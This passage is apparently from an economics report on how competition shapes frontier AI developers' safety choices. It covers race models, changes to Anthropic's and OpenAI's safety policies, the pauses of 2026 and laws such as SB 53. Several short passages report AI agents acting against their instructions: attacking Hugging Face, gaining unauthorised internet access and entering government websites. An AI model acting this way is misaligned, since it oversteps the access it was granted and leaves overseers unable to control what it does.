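- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, the companies may either race or keep pace with safety.
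- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the risk is not.

The lower threshold is the extra profit growth when both companies race instead of both slowing down. The upper threshold is the growth a company gives up by slowing down alone. With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9, both companies would prefer restraint, but they can keep racing because neither gains by slowing down alone.

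Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that improves its AI internally can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. With the same numbers, restraint at a disaster rate of 0.9 can survive a delay of up to about 0.61 time units between development and discovery, compared with only about 0.09 at a rate of 0.6. Restraint can survive a longer delay when the technology is more dangerous, because a company that abandons restraint also puts itself at greater risk.

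Knowledge of rivals has the opposite effect in *Racing to the precipice*, where danger rises as teams learn more about one another. Timing probably explains the difference. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, so they use the information mainly to judge how much safety they can cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to one another later, and the threat of a response deters them from cutting safety.

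Fudenberg and Koh model two rivals who can see each other's products, which is a favourable case for slowing down. But they assume the companies care only about their own profits. Companies that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

### How far a prize can speed up development

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the pressure to race. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing to use for improving capability. Using less slows progress, which allows safety knowledge to build up first.

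Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A developer accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier and π the prize's share of what is at stake. In Gan's example, *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25 percent, κ is 7.5 percent and π is one half. The total is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. Under a rule that set one pace for everyone, the threshold would be only 0.25 percent, because delaying all developers equally wouldn't change who wins.

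| Situation | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| One adopts the common pace, the others respond | – | 57% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule without that limit | 69 months | 6% |

When one developer slows down, its rivals cut the share of their computing used for capability research from 50 percent to 35 percent. UChicago Harris also describes rivals slowing down in response to a convincing commitment. But in Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves only 27 percent of what a common rule would.

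Extra safety work has a similar limitation. If all developers raise the share of computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

One surprising result is that complete openness would remove the race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. Real open-weight releases fall far short of this because they arrive late, companies keep other research private, and foreign rivals can use what is published.

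The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that developers would use half of their computing for research. The model therefore estimates how different a coordinated pace would be if the scenario were right. Its results are not evidence that AI is this dangerous or that developers are racing this hard.

### A head start compared with a price advantage

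A company loses much less by falling behind in an ordinary market than in a race for a single prize. In the two-client example, the company that let its rival become safer and cheaper still earned 89 percent of its former profit, while the loser of a winner-take-all race gets none of the prize. Safety also made the client more competitive by preventing costly accidents, whereas in a race it mostly takes time.

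In Gan's contest, if three developers are level and one falls half a month behind, its chance of winning drops from 33.3 to about 32.5 percent. For a prize of $100 billion, that is an expected loss of roughly $830 million. The developer in the earlier pricing example lost $50 million from a two-week delay, so a large enough prize could easily matter more than ordinary sales.

Buyers who settle for cheap, adequate models could make the race less intense, because being first is worth less if many customers are happy with a later, cheaper product. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of arriving early lengthens the period from 18 months to 29 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Demand for cheap models might therefore reduce both a developer's income for safety work and its reason to hurry.

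That benefit is far from certain. In Gan's model, developers earn nothing from ordinary customers, and no rival copies their models. A leading developer that expects cheap copies within months may rush even more to earn what it can before they appear. The prize could also be something that customers' preference for cheap models doesn't affect, such as AI that speeds up the developer's own research.

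### Which assumptions change the result

The models disagree less about competition itself than about the conditions under which companies compete.

| Model | Who bears the harm | Do buyers observe safety? | Does the first to arrive take all? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Client companies | Yes | No | Clients often invest a lot, the provider may invest too little |
| *Safety vs. Performance* | The company, through its reputation | Newcomers face less scrutiny | No | Less safe newcomers can compete |
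| Pinter | Everyone | Owners know the agent's goals but can't control it | No | Prices restrain agents unless shared risk is too strong |
| Armstrong and colleagues | All teams | Not modelled | Yes | Teams cut safety to win |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Everyone | Not modelled | Mostly | More companies shift resources to speed |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both companies | Not modelled | No, but a lead raises profit | High risk can produce restraint |
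| Gan | All developers | Not modelled | No, but a head start helps | Developers go much faster than under a common rule |

Changing who bears the harm is enough to reverse the two-client result. Accidents that safety data could prevent made up 0.1 of each client's original unit cost of 0.4. If outsiders bear that harm instead, each client's unit cost is 0.3 whether or not it invests. It earns 0.0784 without the safety data and 0.0534 with it, so neither client buys any. Neither would invest if the clients had to pay for half of the harm, because a client that invested alone would gain 0.0146 before paying for the data, which costs 0.025.

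A provider's incentive to invest in safety depends on what buyers can observe. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider earns back some of its safety spending because clients know how much money a safer model will save them. If clients didn't know this, the result would be the market for lemons described earlier, although they would still have a reason to add safety data of their own.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) assumes that each buyer requires a minimum quality and pays only for a model that reaches it. Its economic model doesn't include safety, but by the same logic, a developer that better protects third parties gains sales only if some buyer's minimum requires that protection.

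In a race, making developers bear the harm they cause helps but may not be enough. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent if each developer had to count all of the hazard from its own research, rather than a third of it. Making the prize independent of speed instead would lower the probability to 12 percent. But when the model starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, developers slow down more if they have to count the full hazard than if the prize is independent of speed.

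## How developers have acted when safety and competition conflicted

Developers have mostly kept safeguards that placed little burden on them and withdrawn promises that could have made them fall behind competitors. They also paused or delayed powerful models several times in 2026, usually after their own AI agents had done something alarming. Business customers barely reacted to either kind of decision.

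### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. That promise didn't depend on what rivals did.

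On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, so the promise was untested when the company dropped it.

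Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such a trial ends. Governments had moved slowly, and no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. According to a report Anthropic cites from the research organisation RAND, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

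Anthropic openly cited competition as one reason for easing its safety restrictions. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost quotes a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

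Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, mainly for models that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
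| Close rivals have weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

A close race against careless rivals is where a binding promise would matter most, and also where keeping it would cost most.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including its protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it had introduced alone and "at reasonable costs". The claim about cost is believable because its newest filter costs little to run.

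Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now expect nothing from it that would interfere much with business. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewritten policy, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. But a promise that lapses when rivals don't match it can't do much to slow a race, even if that condition was public.

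Later versions soften the change without reversing it. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover, which leaves the decision to the company. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2.

Customers didn't visibly punish Anthropic for any of this. By October, more of Ramp's businesses were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. In November, the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Sales might have been higher without the change, but most customers had nothing to notice because the products stayed the same.

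### OpenAI's allowance for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust the requirements in its *Preparedness Framework* if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework normally forbids the release of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards during development too. Before adjusting these requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

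The reasoning works best for deliberate misuse, because refusing to help criminals does less good if they can already get the same help from another model. It works badly for accidents, because a rival's unsafe agent doesn't make OpenAI's agent any less likely to break into someone's computers.

Cheap open-weight models could weaken frontier companies' safety requirements even if they never took a customer from OpenAI. Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks when government testers asked it to, and a more capable successor might count as a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A frontier company could then cite that model as grounds to lower its own requirements. Anthropic's commitment to match better safeguards encourages stronger protection, but it covers only safeguards that Anthropic can afford as easily as its rival can.

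In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI wanted rules that better covered training as well as release. It didn't mention the provision about rivals in its announcement.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI was by then in its first big slowdown. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

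Axios reports that Anthropic first said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had paused training, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also taken real-world actions against its instructions. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to a joint letter about pacing AI development. A commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI suggested that next time the companies should act "before there’s any absurd loss of control events".

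OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation.

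During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Safety conflicted with sales here because customers who give an agent a long job want it to persist.

Sales figures for the following month don't show customers leaving OpenAI in large numbers. Kharazian found that in October businesses' spending on tokens grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic, while the share of businesses paying OpenAI stayed flat. One month of data can't separate the effect of the pause from the effects of price cuts or new features. Customers also had little reason to leave, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November. If the pause lets a rival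 overtake OpenAI, the effect on sales will appear later.

A shortage of computing may have made the pause cheaper. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. A company that has to turn customers away can, at least in principle, earn money by serving them with chips that would otherwise have trained its next model. It is unclear how much computing OpenAI moved this way.

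Anthropic's next delay was different because, by its own account, no incident had forced it. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the models' alignment and protect their parameters from theft. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which had delayed some launches.

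Delaying pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks set Anthropic back, although its current models stayed on sale, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. At an assumed $1 million a year each, that diverts about $100 million worth of labour a year from making models more capable.

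Rivals weren't obviously slowing down in return. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model.

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is poor evidence that the market rewards caution. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and some investors may have been buying for that reason.

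Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on better ones. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The company is therefore willing to wait, on its own, at most a quarter as long as it would if its rivals had to wait too. One would expect this from the race models, in which a common rule slows development much more than one developer's restraint does.

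Anthropic's earliest delay may have hurt its business the most, because arriving late in a new market can do far more damage than releasing a later version late. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT was still far more popular than Claude. The delay may explain only a little of that gap, since the two products differ in many other ways.

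### Whether a reputation for safety sells

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a developer can benefit from adopting a responsible practice and so push competitors to adopt it too, in a "Race to the Top". Amodei also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points", a claim that is hard to check from outside the company.

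Anthropic's lead among Ramp's customers, 44.8 percent to OpenAI's 40.6 in October, looks at first like support for the idea. But only 56.8 percent of the businesses paid for AI at all, so the share that paid both companies was at least

44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6 percent.

That is nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers. A business that buys from both companies isn't choosing a careful developer over a less careful one.

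Coding is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's success. Engineering teams account for most of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and Claude Code is popular with programmers. Coding could also explain why businesses pay Anthropic a higher average price. SpaceXAI, which has no comparable reputation for caution, gained 2.2 percentage points in October, twice as much as Anthropic. Kharazian attributes that gain to SpaceXAI's coding product and a popular agent.

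A cleaner test would be an event that changed a developer's reputation but not its product, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 comes fairly close. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep it out of military contracts. Claude then became the top free app in Apple's US App Store.

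So a public stand can probably attract consumers, at least for a while. But free downloads may bring in little money, and heavy news coverage alone can increase an app's downloads. Users may also have been rewarding the company for protecting people like themselves from surveillance, and might not pay for a filter that stops strangers from committing fraud or building a bioweapon. Business sales from that spring would also be hard to interpret, because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the same week, so the sales would reflect both any reward for the stand and any penalty for the withdrawal.

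In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the coalition accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February retreat. Anthropic still went ahead with its record share sale.

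Amodei addressed some of these complaints in an essay at the end of the month. He admitted many mistakes but said the company's record validates its strategy, and that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable. He also proposed legal limits on using AI to build more capable AI. The essay does not resolve the critics' main objection, since Anthropic can still decide for itself when to stop waiting.

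Employees may reward safety more reliably than customers do. Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. The only evidence for this is his own account, but it is plausible because AI companies compete so hard for researchers. Researchers can also punish a company. Nolan notes that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them because they think it has brought self-improving AI closer.

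Some safety practices have spread. Within months of Anthropic publishing the first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones, and some companies added filters for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. This imitation benefits people outside these companies, but it also removes whatever commercial advantage the first company had. Frameworks are also easy to copy, and publishing one doesn't mean that a company would stop training when stopping would hurt its business.

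### How laws change the reward

When customers won't pay to protect people other than themselves, the law can make it expensive for developers to neglect those people. The two best-known laws on frontier AI apply mainly to large models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation that triggers the main duties | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
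| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million a year for the fullest duties |
| Main duties | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework, report on new models and critical safety incidents |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

These laws turn some voluntary practices into obligations. A large developer doesn't have to build a separate safety programme for each law. OpenAI, for example, covers both in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. A developer covered by these laws can't save the whole cost of the required work by being less careful than a rival that is also covered.

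Many cheap models fall below the thresholds. A common estimate of the number of operations needed for training is

6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

The thresholds also become less protective as training gets more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A much cheaper model with the same capability as a currently regulated one could then fall outside California's rules. Regulators would have to lower the threshold or test for dangerous capabilities directly.

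Anthropic has supported this kind of exemption. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers while giving smaller competitors an advantage. Such rules seem reasonable as long as the smaller competitors' models are less dangerous. They also widen the price gap slightly, because frontier developers pay for duties that smaller competitors avoid.

The size of the penalty also matters. In the earlier example, a two-week delay cost a developer $50 million, so the threat of a single $1 million fine in California wouldn't persuade it to wait. Under the European law, a company with worldwide revenue of $50 billion could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which is enough to make waiting worthwhile if the company thinks regulators would detect the violation.

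Liability can apply to models of any size, but it has less effect on companies with little to lose. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and halves a 0.2 percent yearly chance of causing $10 billion in damage. It prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so a developer rich enough to pay for the whole disaster would buy it. A developer with only $1 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth only 0.1 percent of $1 billion, or $1 million a year, to it. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer saves money by going without.

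Compulsory insurance for the full $10 billion could solve this problem. The small developer would buy the safeguard if doing so lowered its premium by more than $5 million a year. But the insurer must be able to judge how well the safeguard works, and a downloaded model that thousands of strangers have altered is hard to insure.

Large customers can act faster than courts by making a safeguard a condition of purchase. If a contract would bring in $20 million of profit, a developer has good reason to spend $5 million meeting its conditions, and may then offer the safer model to everyone. But procurement helps only if the buyer wants the safeguard, and the Pentagon used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions.

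Competition law may discourage developers from slowing down together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways they could cooperate, such as testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and agreeing to pause at certain danger thresholds. An agreement to pause could look like an illegal restriction of output. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter cooperation, and proposes legal protection or clearer guidance. A law that required the same delay of every developer would avoid this problem.

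Governments can also raise the cost of selling frontier models without touching cheap ones. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they didn't return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. If those models brought in 11.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was Fable 5's share of Ramp customers' spending with Anthropic that summer, the lost 19 days were worth at most

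0.114 × 19/365 ≈ 0.6 percent

of a year's revenue. The loss would have been smaller if customers switched to cheaper Claude models in the meantime. The lesson for buyers may have cost Anthropic more, because a company that can't afford to lose its AI model overnight now has another reason to choose an open-weight one and run it itself.
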